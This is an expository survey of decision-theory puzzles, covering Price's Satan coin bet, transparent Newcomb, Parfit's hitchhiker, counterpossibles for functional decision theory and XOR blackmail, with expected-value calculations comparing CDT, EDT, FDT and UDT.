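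Price starts from Lewis's "Principal Principle", which is roughly that our degrees of belief should match the objective chances we know of. Lewis allowed an exception for "inadmissible" evidence, such as news from a crystal ball about how a coin will land. In Price's example, God offers a free bet on a fair coin that pays $100 for a correct bet on heads and $50 for a correct bet on tails. Satan, who can see the future, truthfully adds that when the agent bets, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time.

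If she goes by the coin's chances, betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails is worth $25. If she goes by Satan's figures, heads is worth $1 and tails is worth $49.50. Price thinks it is obvious that she should bet on tails, and Lewis's exception seems to support this.

Price then turns the example into a Newcomb problem. An opaque box will contain $1,000,000 if a fair coin lands tails at midnight, and nothing if it lands heads. The agent may also take a visible $1,000. Satan tells her that the coin lands tails for 99% of people who take one box and heads for 99% of those who take both. EDT recommends taking one box, by the same margin as in the original problem. Price argues that if she should use Satan's information in the bet, she should also use it here.

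His remedy is to redefine causal dependence so that B depends causally on A if an expert would treat A as changing the probability of B when working out the *evidential* value of doing A. On this definition, one-boxing raises the chance of tails, so CDT agrees with EDT. He allows people to keep the ordinary meaning of "cause", but thinks they must then admit that CDT gives bad advice in such cases.

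A causal theorist can avoid this conclusion by letting Satan's information change her probability that the coin lands tails, while using the same probability for both options. In the simple bet, tails is the better choice once that probability exceeds two thirds. In the Newcomb version, CDT then recommends taking both boxes whatever the probability is.

Price anticipates part of this reply by adding an option not to bet. If she doesn't bet, the coin lands tails only half the time, so the 99% figure applies only if she bets. He concludes that CDT has to return to 50% and recommend heads. But if b is her probability of betting, her overall probability of tails is 0.5 + 0.49b, which exceeds two thirds once b is above 34%. Someone who expects to accept a free bet will have a b well above that. Price might object that people can't predict their own acts while deliberating. The tension he finds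 is also harder to avoid in Lewis's own version of CDT, which describes the agent's situation in terms of chances and leaves unclear whether she should use those chances or Satan's figures.

In *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu (2018) ask why causation should guide choice at all. They use an example from a 1954 paper by Dummett, who imagines saying "Click!" before opening each envelope and finding, over several months, that none contains a bill. They add a charge of tuppence for saying it. A two-boxer would keep quiet, since silence saves tuppence whatever the envelope contains. Dummett thinks it would be rational to go on saying "Click!"

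The causal theorist could insist that causes never come after their effects, but then she has to explain why that should constrain a rule for choosing. If she instead says that a cause is whatever we can rationally use as a means, she has to know whether saying "Click!" is rational before she can call it a cause, so CDT can't settle whether it is rational. She can still reply that the envelope would have contained no bill even if she had kept quiet. This is unlikely to persuade Dummett, who distrusted our judgments about what would have happened in such unusual cases.

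Even if Price and Liu are right about "Click!", their argument doesn't support cutting off a thumb. Price's own test for unusual cases is whether people who follow EDT would do better if we assigned decision policies at random. People who say "Click!" receive fewer bills, and one-boxers in Price's coin case get the million more often. But if we assigned the policy of cutting to half the diggers at random, they would find no more statues than the rest, as long as everyone was still equally well placed to find one.

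### Looking absurd without being irrational

Bourne and Caddick Bourne argue that cases like these can't decide between the theories, because each side judges the other by standards the other rejects. They don't try to prove that CDT is correct. The person who cuts off her thumb can point to the statue, and the person who keeps both thumbs can reply that the cutter could have kept hers and still had the statue. Each has missed out on something, but neither has a reason to change her mind.

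Bourne and Caddick Bourne compare this to walking under a ladder. A man who rejects superstition ignores a friend's warning and takes the shorter path under the ladder. He immediately trips, his keys fall down a drain and a car crushes his hat. He chose well but still looks ridiculous, because events have unfolded as if his friend were right. They call this absurdity and treat it as an aesthetic drawback. Both choices in Newcomb's problem risk it. The two-boxer looks like someone who talked herself out of $1 million, and the one-boxer looks like someone who turned down $1,000.

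Bourne and Caddick Bourne use this to answer Price, who thinks his view of causation protects one-boxers from the question "why aren't you richer?" On that view, a one-boxer would not have been richer if she had taken both boxes. They reply that this was never needed. The two-boxer also denies that she would have been richer if she had chosen differently, but the one-boxer's taunt still embarrasses her. The man under the ladder looks ridiculous because of what his friend believes, whether or not he believes it too.

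This explains why the taunts persist and why they prove so little, but it doesn't show that both choices are rational. Two people can each find the other absurd even when one of them is wrong, as the ladder example suggests. To conclude that no further argument could settle the matter, we would have to assume that there is no common standard for judging the two theories, and the taunts can't establish that.

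Bourne and Caddick Bourne also defend Price's "mad-dog objectivist", who bets on heads despite Satan's warning because the coin is fair. They say she can explain her losses as the two-boxer does, by claiming that the rewards went to irrational people. But a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty would have got nothing by taking only that box, whereas an objectivist who bets on heads and sees tails would have won $50 by betting on tails. She can say only that she gave herself a better objective chance of a larger prize, though she had excellent evidence that she would not win it.

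In a case that Bourne and Caddick Bourne call FLUKOMB, the predictor receives an accurate record from the future of how many boxes the agent actually takes. Someone who decides to take both could get the million only if an accident made her take one. They think a causal theorist may still try to take both, reasoning that if the million is there, she should at least try to get the extra $1,000 as well. They add that she may instead take one box, because successfully taking both causes the opaque box to be empty.

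Only the second line of reasoning fits CDT as a theory about the effects of acts. The number of boxes she takes causes the record, and the record causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. If an accident would stop her from taking the second box 1% of the time, deciding to take both is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $10,990, while taking one is worth $1,000,000. When she argues for trying to take both, she treats the contents as fixed, although they depend causally on what she does. The fatalist in the air raid makes the same mistake. In THUMBS, by contrast, her act can cause the description in the newspaper but not the discovery of the statue, so CDT still recommends keeping both thumbs.

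## Two open boxes whose contents you have seen

The agent at the archaeological dig could at least doubt her newspaper. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the large box is transparent too, and the agent can see $1,000,000 in it and $1,000 in the small one. She may take only the large box or both. The predictor has already left and can't change anything.

Greene (2018) points out in *Success-First Decision Theories* that an early version comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper. Their subject first takes the contents of the opaque box, learns what they are, and then decides whether to take the $1,000 in the other box as well. Pruss (2025) thinks it should be uncontroversial that someone who knows what the predictor did should take both boxes, though he notes that some people endorse taking only one even then.

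### What the predictor has to predict

In Gary Drescher's version, as Pruss describes it, the boxes are transparent. This description doesn't specify the predictor's rule, and the right choice can depend on that rule. MacDermott and colleagues specify that the predictor fills the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, uses the same rule.

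The agent has four possible policies, because she might respond differently to a full box and an empty one. The table shows what a perfect predictor would do with the large box under this rule and two others.

| Boxes she takes if the large one is full / empty | Fill if she would take one on seeing it full | Fill if she will in fact take one | Fill if she would take one on seeing it empty |
|---|---|---|---|
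| One / one | full | full | full |
| One / two | full | either | empty |
| Two / one | empty | neither | full |
| Two / two | empty | empty | empty |

The natural-sounding rule in the middle column fails for the third policy. If the predictor fills the box, the agent takes both, and if it leaves the box empty, she takes one, so the predictor is wrong either way. She behaves like the contrary agent in the election forecasts. Arbital concludes that no predictor could follow this rule for every possible agent. The second policy has the opposite problem, since the predictor would be right whether or not it filled the box.

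The rule in the last column is consistent, but it reverses the best response to a full box. Under it, the most profitable policy is to take both boxes if the large one is full and only the large one if it is empty, which earns $1,001,000. The rest of this section uses the first rule unless otherwise noted.

The predictor's accuracy also needs a careful definition. Arbital's predictor has played a couple of dozen games, and everyone who saw a full box took only that box. Some who saw an empty box insisted indignantly that they would have left the $1,000 behind had the box been full, but nobody can check. The calculations below assume that the predictor correctly predicts 99% of the agents who would take only one box on seeing it full, and 99% of those who would take both.

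### Why evidential decision theory changes its advice

Once the agent has seen the million and updated, P(full) = 1, and it stays 1 whichever act she supposes. EDT and CDT therefore give the same figures:

one box: 1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000

both boxes: 1 × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000

Both theories recommend taking both boxes, since taking only one can no longer be good news about the contents. Arbital explains that if she imagines learning that she took both, she concludes that the predictor has made its first mistake, not that she is wrong about what she saw.

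This depends on the predictor being more likely to err than her eyes are. Suppose an empty box has a one-in-a-million chance of looking full to her. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, then the probability that the box is empty, given that it looks full and she takes both, is about 0.01%. That possibility adds about $99 to the expected value of taking one box relative to taking both, which is less than the extra $1,000 she gets by taking both. If the predictor errs only once in 100,000 cases, the probability rises to about 9% and the amount to about $91,000, so EDT recommends taking one box. If neither the predictor nor her eyes can err, taking both boxes after seeing a full one has probability 0, so its expected value is undefined in EDT.

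Pruss shows that an agent can be in nearly the same position when the box is opaque. If she knows she has the character of a one-boxer, she can infer that the predictor has put the million in. Pruss thinks she should then take both boxes, even though she predicts that she won't, just as people with weak wills often predict that they won't do the rational thing.

The agreement between EDT and CDT weakens one argument for EDT. If one-boxers' greater wealth is a reason to accept EDT in the ordinary problem, then the same reasoning counts against EDT here. Agents who take only one transparent box tend to end up richer than followers of EDT, because people who would take both boxes on seeing a full one seldom see a full one.

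### The four policies and what they earn

UDT compares the policies by the agent's probabilities before she looked. With a 99% accurate predictor, their average winnings are:

| Policy (full / empty) | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| One / two | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 | $990,010 |
| One / one | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 | $990,000 |
| Two / two | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 | $11,000 |
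| Two / one | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 0 | $10,010 |

UDT recommends the first policy, so an agent who sees the million leaves the $1,000 behind. She has no doubt that the million is there, but she is carrying out the response that made a full box likely.

Arbital describes how an agent could exploit the predictor to learn about the stock market. Suppose she has until evening to choose, and decides to take one box if the market rises that day and both if it falls. To predict her choice, the predictor has to predict the market. If she finds the large box full in the morning, she can borrow money and bet on a rise, then wait for the market to close before choosing. This advance information could be worth far more than a million dollars. An empty box would forecast a fall, but only if her bets don't move the market and she would have followed the same plan had the box been full.

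### How FDT reasons about a box it has not emptied

FDT gives the same figures using a different formula, in which the agent sets the output of her procedure for the observation she has made.

1. She sees the million, so she is choosing her procedure's output for the input "the large box is full."
2. She supposes that this output is "one box." The predictor's model of her gives the same output for the same input, so there is a 99% chance that the predictor fills the box and she gets $1,000,000. In the other 1%, the predictor errs, and she sees an empty box and takes both for $1,000. The total is $990,010.
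3. She supposes that the output is "both boxes." The model's output changes too, so there is a 99% chance that the box is empty and she gets $1,000. In the other 1%, it is full and she gets $1,001,000. The total is $11,000.
4. She compares the totals and takes one box.

In the third step, she is mostly considering situations in which she never saw a million dollars, even though she is looking at it. FDT allows this because it doesn't condition on her observation. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the predictor's accurate model of the agent as, in effect, a "twin" inside the predictor's mind. She therefore doesn't consider situations in which she takes both boxes while an accurate model of her takes only one.

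The word "if" can introduce two kinds of supposition. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* illustrates them with the Kennedy assassination. If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did, but it doesn't follow that if Oswald *hadn't* killed Kennedy, someone else *would have*. Likewise, someone watching the agent stand in front of a full box can say both "If she takes both, the predictor has made a mistake" and "If she were disposed to take both, that box would probably be empty." EDT uses the first kind of supposition and FDT uses the second, so they can recommend different choices given the same facts.

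### Two changes to causal decision theory

MacDermott and colleagues represent the case with a mechanised causal graph. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each event, with arrows from causes to effects. A mechanised graph adds a node for the mechanism behind each event. The mechanism behind the agent's act is her *decision rule*, which fixes what she does for each thing she might see. Arrows lead from this rule to her act and, through the predictor's method, to the prediction.

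CDT intervenes on the act and conditions on the observation. This intervention cuts the arrow from the decision rule to the act, so the act gives no evidence about the prediction. In this framework, FDT instead intervenes on the decision rule and doesn't condition on the observation. Making these two changes one at a time shows how each affects the choice in front of a full box.

| | Conditions on seeing the box full | Doesn't condition on it |
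|---|---|---|
| Chooses an act | two boxes | two boxes |
| Chooses a decision rule | two boxes | one box |

In the top row, the act can't affect the prediction, so taking both boxes always gains an extra $1,000. In the bottom-left cell, choosing the rule "take both" would make a full box unlikely, but conditioning on the full box brings its probability back to 1. An agent will favor taking one box only if she chooses a rule instead of an act and doesn't condition on what she has seen. With an opaque box, choosing a rule is enough, because she hasn't observed the prediction.

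These are close to the two ideas that *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) proposes for moving beyond CDT and EDT, which are policy selection and logical counterfactuals. One-boxing in Transparent Newcomb requires only policy selection, because the agent's decision rule causally influences the prediction. This is why an updateless CDT agent also takes one box.

Arbital seems to contradict the bottom left of the table. It says that timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, takes one box even if the agent updates. The two accounts differ in the order of the steps. MacDermott and colleagues set the decision rule first and then condition on the full box, so the box stays full. In Arbital's version of TDT, the agent first uses the full box to learn about the background, such as how good the predictor is. She then supposes a different output and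 recalculates everything that depends on it, including the contents of the box. "Updating" can therefore mean holding fixed everything one has seen, or only the parts that don't depend on one's choice. In the second sense, an agent who updates and takes one box here would still refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, because the coin doesn't depend on her choice.

### Whether the observer is the simulation

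Neal's point that the agent might be a conscious simulation run by the predictor applies to open boxes too. The predictor might simulate her seeing a full box to learn what she would do, so an agent who sees a million dollars can't be sure that the money is real. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a LessWrong post that attacks FDT, reports that many of FDT's defenders have made this argument.

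Let s be the probability she assigns to being the simulation, and suppose she wants the real person to get the money. If she is the simulation, choosing one box raises the chance that the predictor fills the real box from 1% to 99%, which is worth about $980,000. If she is real, choosing one box costs her $1,000. CDT therefore recommends one box if s is above about one in a thousand.

The open box makes the suspicion that she is a simulation stronger than in Neal's version, where the box is opaque. The predictor always shows the simulation a full box, because the rule concerns her response to a full box. But if she is disposed to take both, the real box is full only 1% of the time. If each agent with this disposition is simulated once, about 99% of those who see a full box are simulations.

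This argument changes the problem, though. In the original case the agent sees a full box, whereas here either she or a simulation of her seems to see one. As with the opaque box, CDT again recommends both boxes if the model isn't conscious or the agent doesn't care about the real person, while FDT still recommends one. The simulation reading therefore gives some agents a good reason to take one box, but it doesn't support FDT's claim that an agent should take one even when she is certain that the million is real.

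### The hitchhiker who has reached the city

A more familiar version of the case is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. The driver will take her to the city if and only if he predicts that she will then withdraw $1,000 and give it to him. He can't make her pay once they arrive, but he reads people well and is right 99% of the time. She cares only about her own interests, and dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. She is now in the city, standing at the cash machine.

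Arriving in the city corresponds to seeing a full box, and paying corresponds to leaving the $1,000. The payoffs are −$1,000 for being rescued and paying, $0 for being rescued and not paying, and −$1,000,000 for being left behind. Adding $1,001,000 to each gives $1,000,000, $1,001,000 and $1,000, which are exactly the winnings in transparent Newcomb for someone who takes both boxes when the large one is empty. Someone disposed to pay loses an average of

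0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990,

and someone disposed not to pay loses an average of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. The difference is again $979,010.

CDT and EDT both recommend that the hitchhiker not pay, because she is already safe whether or not she pays. The driver can foresee this, so he leaves 99% of agents who follow either theory in the desert. FDT and UDT recommend paying if what the driver reads in her face depends on how she would decide in the city.

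Many people who would take both transparent boxes would pay the driver. Their willingness may come partly from gratitude or a belief that people should keep their promises, though the story excludes these motives by making the hitchhiker selfish. The case also shows that the reasoning doesn't depend on simulations. The driver judges the hitchhiker's face without creating a conscious copy of her, so she has no reason to suspect that the city is unreal.

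### Binding oneself in advance

Nobody disputes that she should bind herself to pay, or to take one box, if she can do so before the prediction. Schwarz agrees for Newcomb's problem but denies that this settles what an unbound agent should choose. Binding turns her later self into an automaton that executes a plan instead of making a decision.

*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the agent could put $1,001 in escrow before seeing the boxes and get it back only if she takes one box. If she then sees a full box, taking it alone leaves her $1 better off than taking both, so CDT and EDT both recommend one box.

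Whether CDT and EDT recommend the deposit depends on when she can make it. Before the prediction, CDT recommends it because it causes the predictor to expect one-boxing. After the prediction but before she looks, CDT recommends against it because it costs her the $1,000 she could otherwise take, whatever the large box holds. EDT still recommends it then if making it is good evidence of a full box. Once she has seen the million, neither theory recommends it. At all three times, FDT recommends taking only the large box, without any deposit, which Yudkowsky and Soares count as one of FDT's advantages.

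### Judging theories by their results

Greene defends what he calls "success-first" theories, including those of David Gauthier, Edward McClennen and Christopher Meacham. Their supporters judge a decision rule by how well its users fare, instead of deriving it from axioms of rational choice. Greene compares the decision theorist to a pharmacist who tests which medicines work. He also borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails" and win a prize if they match. Standard game theory recommends choosing at random, which wins half the time. In practice a large majority say "heads" and do much better, and Schelling thought this was enough to make their rule rational.

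Suppose an experimenter randomly tells people looking at a full box to take only that box or to take both, and the predictor could not foresee the instructions. Those told to take both leave with $1,000 more than those told to take one. Now suppose the experimenter instead assigns people a decision theory before the prediction. Those whose theory recommends taking one box when they see it is full leave with $979,010 more, on average, than those whose theory recommends taking both. Both experiments measure causal effects, so Greene thinks the dispute is about whether to vary acts or decision theories, and has little to do with how to define expected utility.

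The main reply is that a good policy can require an irrational act. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz grants that one-boxers do better with transparent boxes but still calls their choice irrational, because taking both boxes would certainly gain them another $1,000. The LessWrong post against FDT draws the same distinction. It argues that decision theory is about which decisions are sensible, not which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. A commenter calls this tendentious because it settles the dispute by definition.

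Yudkowsky and Soares give a more substantial answer. They agree that a predictor could unfairly reward a bad theory, for instance by giving a fortune to everyone who picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem cares only about what an agent will do, not how she decides, and they think what she does is up to her. This answer fits open boxes less well than sealed ones. With open boxes, the predictor responds to what she *would* do on seeing a full box. An agent who would take both usually doesn't see a full box, so she is poor because of an act she doesn't perform.

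Greene's more general worry is that an experiment takes place in an actual situation, whereas the rationality of a choice depends on what the agent believes. He proposes describing her beliefs in full, imagining a situation in which they are accurate, and working out which act or theory would do best there. With transparent boxes, we have to decide whether those beliefs include what she has just seen. If they do, every participant in the imagined experiment has a full box, and those who take both boxes do better whether we test acts or theories. If we use her beliefs from before she looked, those who take one box do better. Testing theories therefore supports one-boxing only if we have already decided to judge her by her beliefs before the observation, and whether to do that is what defenders and critics of UDT disagree about.

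Judging by results can also require a choice that looks much stranger. Under the rule in the table's last column, the predictor fills the box if the agent would take only that box on seeing it *empty*. At 99% accuracy, agents who would take only the box if it is empty, and both boxes otherwise, earn an average of $990,990. But one in a hundred of them sees an empty box, takes it, leaves the $1,000 beside it and gets nothing. A success-first theorist has to say that this agent chose rationally. In the bomb case, an agent who makes such a choice loses their life instead of $1,000.

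### Programs that output something else

An agent who is going to take one box has to suppose something mathematically impossible, that her procedure outputs "both boxes." Levinstein and Soares admit in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full statement of FDT needs an account of such suppositions, which Yudkowsky and Soares could not give. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, posted on LessWrong under the name jessicata (2026), Jessica Taylor argues that no such account exists. Her title refers to the fable in which mice agree that a bell on the cat would save them but have no way to put it there.

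FDT needs claims about what would be true if a program, run on a particular input, did something it doesn't do. She calls these claims "computational logical counterfactuals." She works with a consistent mathematical theory strong enough to prove the output of any program that halts. If the agent's procedure outputs "one box," this theory proves that it does. Assuming that it outputs "both boxes" then leads to a contradiction, so, as with the copies at their whiteboards, the theory proves both that the large box would be empty in that case and that it would be full. FDT needs a reason to accept the first claim and reject the second.

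Yudkowsky and Soares described the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical." But jessicata thinks it is also philosophical, because the question of what would follow from a different output isn't well posed. She concludes that FDT is ill-defined and that nobody can adequately formalize it.

Philosophers disagree about such suppositions in general. Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* describes the orthodox view that every conditional with an impossible supposition is true. For example, if whales could not have been fish, then "If whales were fish, they would behave differently" and "If whales were fish, they would behave just as they do" are both true. If this view is right, FDT's suppositions can't favor one act over another.

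Others think that some of these conditionals are false. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, takes examples from the theory of computation. No program can decide whether an arbitrary formula of first-order logic is valid, or whether an arbitrary program will halt. Even so, it is true that if the first problem were decidable, the second would be too, and false that all truths of arithmetic would then be decidable. These examples show that reasoning from an impossible supposition can be informative, but they rely on a well-developed theory of which problems would be solvable if others were. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, still lists the lack of a comparable theory as one of the main challenges for FDT.

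Some of FDT's sympathizers accept the criticism and try to repair the theory. *Operationalizing FDT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses Parfit's hitchhiker to try to define what it means to set a program's output. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* concedes that FDT may be under-defined, but its author, a published decision theorist, thinks well-defined variants can do what FDT was meant to do.

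Another repair is to suppose a different program instead of a different output from the same one. A reader asks in the comments on *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* why this is better than imagining the same program running differently, and the reply is that it doesn't lead to contradictions. A program that takes both boxes is possible, even if the agent's own program isn't one. Schwarz's suggestion that she consider being a different kind of agent avoids the contradiction in the same way. Both proposals still have to specify which other program or kind of agent to imagine, since a program that differs in other ways might receive a different prediction for an unrelated reason.

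In transparent Newcomb, this repair may be enough. If the predictor examined the agent's program, a program that took both boxes would have caused a different prediction by ordinary physical means, so the updateless version of CDT can recommend one box without supposing anything impossible. If jessicata is right, FDT can't derive this answer in its own way, but a theory that chooses policies by the agent's earlier probabilities can still recommend it. The repair is harder to apply to the two copies at their whiteboards. MacDermott and colleagues point out that physically changing how one copy's source code compiles would not change the other copy. To conclude that both would change, the agent has to suppose that the same code compiles differently everywhere, which is again impossible.

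## A letter whose arrival depends on whether you would pay

An agent looking into a transparent box can see the million dollars itself, but in XOR blackmail she sees only a letter about the thing she cares about. Whether the letter reaches her depends partly on how she would respond to it. Soares and Fallenstein devised the case, and Levinstein and Soares give this version in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

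The agent has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts how she would respond to a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

- She has no termites, and she will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter.
- She has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

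The letter explains this rule but doesn't reveal which statement is true. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or," which means that exactly one of two things is true. Here, they are that she would pay and that she has termites. If the predictor is never wrong, there are four possibilities.

| Does she have termites? | Would she pay? | Which statement is true? | Does the letter come? |
|---|---|---|---|
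| No | Yes | The first | Yes |
| No | No | Neither | No |
| Yes | Yes | Neither | No |
| Yes | No | The second | Yes |

The letter has arrived, and she must decide whether to pay. The predictor did not bring the termites and is not threatening to. In *Termite dilemma*, a LessWrong entry, Yudkowsky objects that this case isn't what people normally mean by blackmail.

### Why evidential decision theory pays

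The letter rules out the two middle rows. Given that she has the letter and pays, she has no termites, and given that she has it and refuses, she does. So

V(pay) = −1,000

V(refuse) = −1,000,000

and EDT recommends paying. It would recommend paying any sum below $1,000,000.

The letter is certain whichever act she considers, but she still doesn't know the fact she cares about, just as the woman with the rash didn't. EDT agreed with CDT in the transparent-box case because no such uncertainty remained.

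Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent who receives the letter pays even if she has perfect self-knowledge. In the smoking case, by contrast, self-knowledge can change EDT's advice, as when the smoker notices her craving. Jeffrey's "ratification" requires an agent to choose an act she would still prefer if she were sure she was going to perform it. Paying passes this test, so ratification doesn't help either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute concludes in *New paper* (2017), its announcement of Levinstein and Soares's work, that the changes that let EDT recommend smoking don't let it escape XOR blackmail.

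### Two reasons for refusing

CDT uses the same probability of termites, p, for both options. Paying is worth −1,000,000p − 1,000 and refusing is worth −1,000,000p, so refusing is better by $1,000 whatever p is. If she expects to refuse, she should conclude from the letter that she has termites. She should then call an exterminator but still refuse to pay the $1,000.

FDT doesn't condition on the letter, so it also considers the situations in which no letter came. Suppose that the chance of termites was 1% before she heard from the predictor. If her procedure's output on seeing the letter is "pay," there is a 99% chance that she has no termites, gets the letter and pays. In the other 1%, she has termites and gets no letter. If the output is "refuse," she never pays, and she gets the letter only if she has termites. So

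F(pay) = −0.99 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 1,000,000 = −10,990

F(refuse) = −0.01 × 1,000,000 = −10,000.

FDT therefore recommends refusing, by a margin of $990. This is $10 less than CDT's margin because someone disposed to pay gets no letter, and so pays nothing, in the 1% of cases where she has termites.

The two theories also disagree about what would have happened if she had paid. Suppose she has termites, gets the letter and refuses. According to CDT, if she had paid, she would still have received the letter, and the predictor would have been wrong. According to FDT, the predictor would have foreseen the payment and not written to her. On both accounts, she would still have had termites. Yudkowsky and Soares think CDT's answer hints at why the theory fails in other cases, because it implies that an infallible predictor would have been wrong. Causal theorists can reply that they imagine this situation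 only to find out what paying would achieve, which is nothing.

An anonymous correspondent raises a different worry in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange with Soares. If the predictor can't be wrong, anyone who pays after getting the letter has no termites, so she seems able to affect the termites after all. The correspondent suggests that never paying is the best strategy at the outset, but that paying is best once the letter has come.

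Soares replies that, because the predictor is accurate, her policy determines which of two pairs of outcomes is possible. If she would pay, she either gets a letter and has no termites, or has termites and gets no letter. If she would refuse, she either gets a letter and has termites, or has neither. Her policy has no influence on whether she has termites. To make the prediction, the predictor has to consider what she would do if she had no termites and got the letter. Because she would refuse, the predictor never sends her the letter when she has no termites.

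### Different letters, the same termites

The table compares 10,000 homeowners who would pay with 10,000 who would refuse.

| | Would pay | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Infested houses | 100 | 100 |
| Letters to infested houses | 0 | 100 |
| Letters to termite-free houses | 9,900 | 0 |
| Total payments | $9.9 million | $0 |
| Average loss per homeowner | $10,990 | $10,000 |

Whether people always pay or always refuse affects who receives a letter and what it indicates, but each group has 100 infested houses. Someone who always pays will probably get a reassuring letter, though she is as likely to have termites as someone who always refuses. Like Isaacs and Levinstein's prisoner who pays to see more red lights, she spends money to influence her evidence.

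The homeowner who would pay ends up no better informed than the one who would refuse. If both know that the predictor is considering their houses, the refuser can infer from getting no letter that her house is free of termites, and the payer can infer that hers is infested. Both learn whether they have termites, but only the payer is ever charged. Yudkowsky describes the refuser's letter as a valuable free warning.

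The difference of $990 is small only because the predictor asks for so little. In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, an artificial agent that trades stocks thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher sends a similar letter asking for $100 million. EDT recommends paying, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. In millions of dollars, the expected loss for an agent that would pay is

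0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2,

whereas for one that would refuse it is 0.004 × 150 = 0.6.

EDT can recommend paying even if the predictor is fallible. Suppose it correctly predicts the choices of 99% of homeowners, whether or not they would pay and whether or not they have termites. Given the letter, the probability of termites is about 0.01% if the agent pays and 50% if she refuses, so EDT favors paying by about $499,000. Soares thinks the problem probably still arises at 51% accuracy if termites cost enough compared with the payment. With the figures used here, EDT recommends paying if the accuracy is above about 51.3%.

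### When the predictor brings the termites

Carlsmith thinks philosophers often dismiss EDT too quickly, but he finds XOR blackmail its most troubling counterexample. One objection to paying is that it comes too late, because the recipient either already has termites or doesn't. Carlsmith tests this with a more "active" predictor that writes to everyone once a year. The letter says that the predictor has already forecast whether the recipient would pay $1,000 on receiving it. If the predictor forecast that she would pay, it left her house alone. Otherwise, it gave her termites. He adds that we can imagine a predictor that isn't after money and will send the letters no matter what people do, so refusing to pay deters nothing.

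It is just as late when this letter arrives, but people who would pay now have far fewer termites. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and termites have no other source, the average losses are

pay: 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $11,000

refuse: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000.

Adding $1,001,000 to each outcome turns the payoffs into those of Newcomb's problem, where paying corresponds to one-boxing. CDT recommends refusing, unless paying this year would cause the predictor to expect payment next year. EDT, FDT and UDT recommend paying. Carlsmith finds paying more intuitive here than in XOR blackmail, which suggests that lateness is not the whole explanation.

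Soares and Fallenstein describe another variant, in which the threat is real. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost the researcher and a wealthy artificial agent $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million to stop it. The researcher can predict the agent perfectly and will release the virus only if the agent would pay. Once the virus is out, CDT and EDT recommend paying, because the agent then loses $100 million instead of $150 million. FDT and UDT recommend refusing, and an agent who would refuse never faces the virus.

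| | XOR blackmail | Active predictor | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent's policy affects | Whether the letter comes | Whether she has termites | Whether the researcher releases the virus |
| EDT | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| CDT | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| FDT and UDT | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

A commenter on *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* tries to reconcile the two sides in ransom cases by distinguishing a rational policy from a rational act. This distinction can't reconcile EDT with the other theories in XOR blackmail, because refusing is the better policy and, by CDT's standard, also the better act once the letter has arrived. Unlike someone who takes only one transparent box, the refuser gives up nothing she could cause herself to have.

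### Defending the payment

An evidentialist can defend paying as Ahmed and Price defended betting on the Red Sox, by comparing people who have the same information. Among those who received the letter, the payers lose $1,000 each and the refusers lose $1,000,000 each. But this comparison leaves out the 100 payers who have termites and received no letter.

Carlsmith imagines the predictor doing this every day. A termite-free homeowner who always pays would get a letter each morning and lose $365,000 a year. If she were disposed to refuse, she would get letters only when she had termites. Carlsmith doubts that EDT would ever tell her to stop paying, since each new letter still comes only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will refuse.

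EDT might recommend that she stop paying if today's choice were good evidence of all her later ones. Paying today would then be a sign that she will pay every day, and if she expected more than about 1,000 letters, the payments would cost more than a single infestation. EDT would then recommend refusing because termites would be the less expensive bad news, but she would still be treating her refusal as a sign that she has them.

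### Committing before the letter comes

Before any letter arrives, EDT values a commitment to pay at −$10,990 and a commitment to refuse at −$10,000. It therefore recommends spending up to $990 on a binding commitment to refuse. If the commitment makes paying impossible, she gets a letter only if she has termites, and she then has no decision to make about paying.

Resolving to refuse is not enough if she thinks there is even a one-in-a-million chance that she will break the resolution. When the letter comes, EDT still values paying at −$1,000 and refusing at −$1,000,000, so it recommends breaking the resolution. A good predictor will foresee this and write to her when she has no termites.

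If she is certain that she will refuse, P(pay) is 0 and the expected value of paying is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares say this certainty is the only way to stop an EDT agent from paying. They argue, following Joyce, that EDT can't be the correct theory of rational choice if it gives good results only after someone else has identified the best act and convinced the agent that she will perform it.

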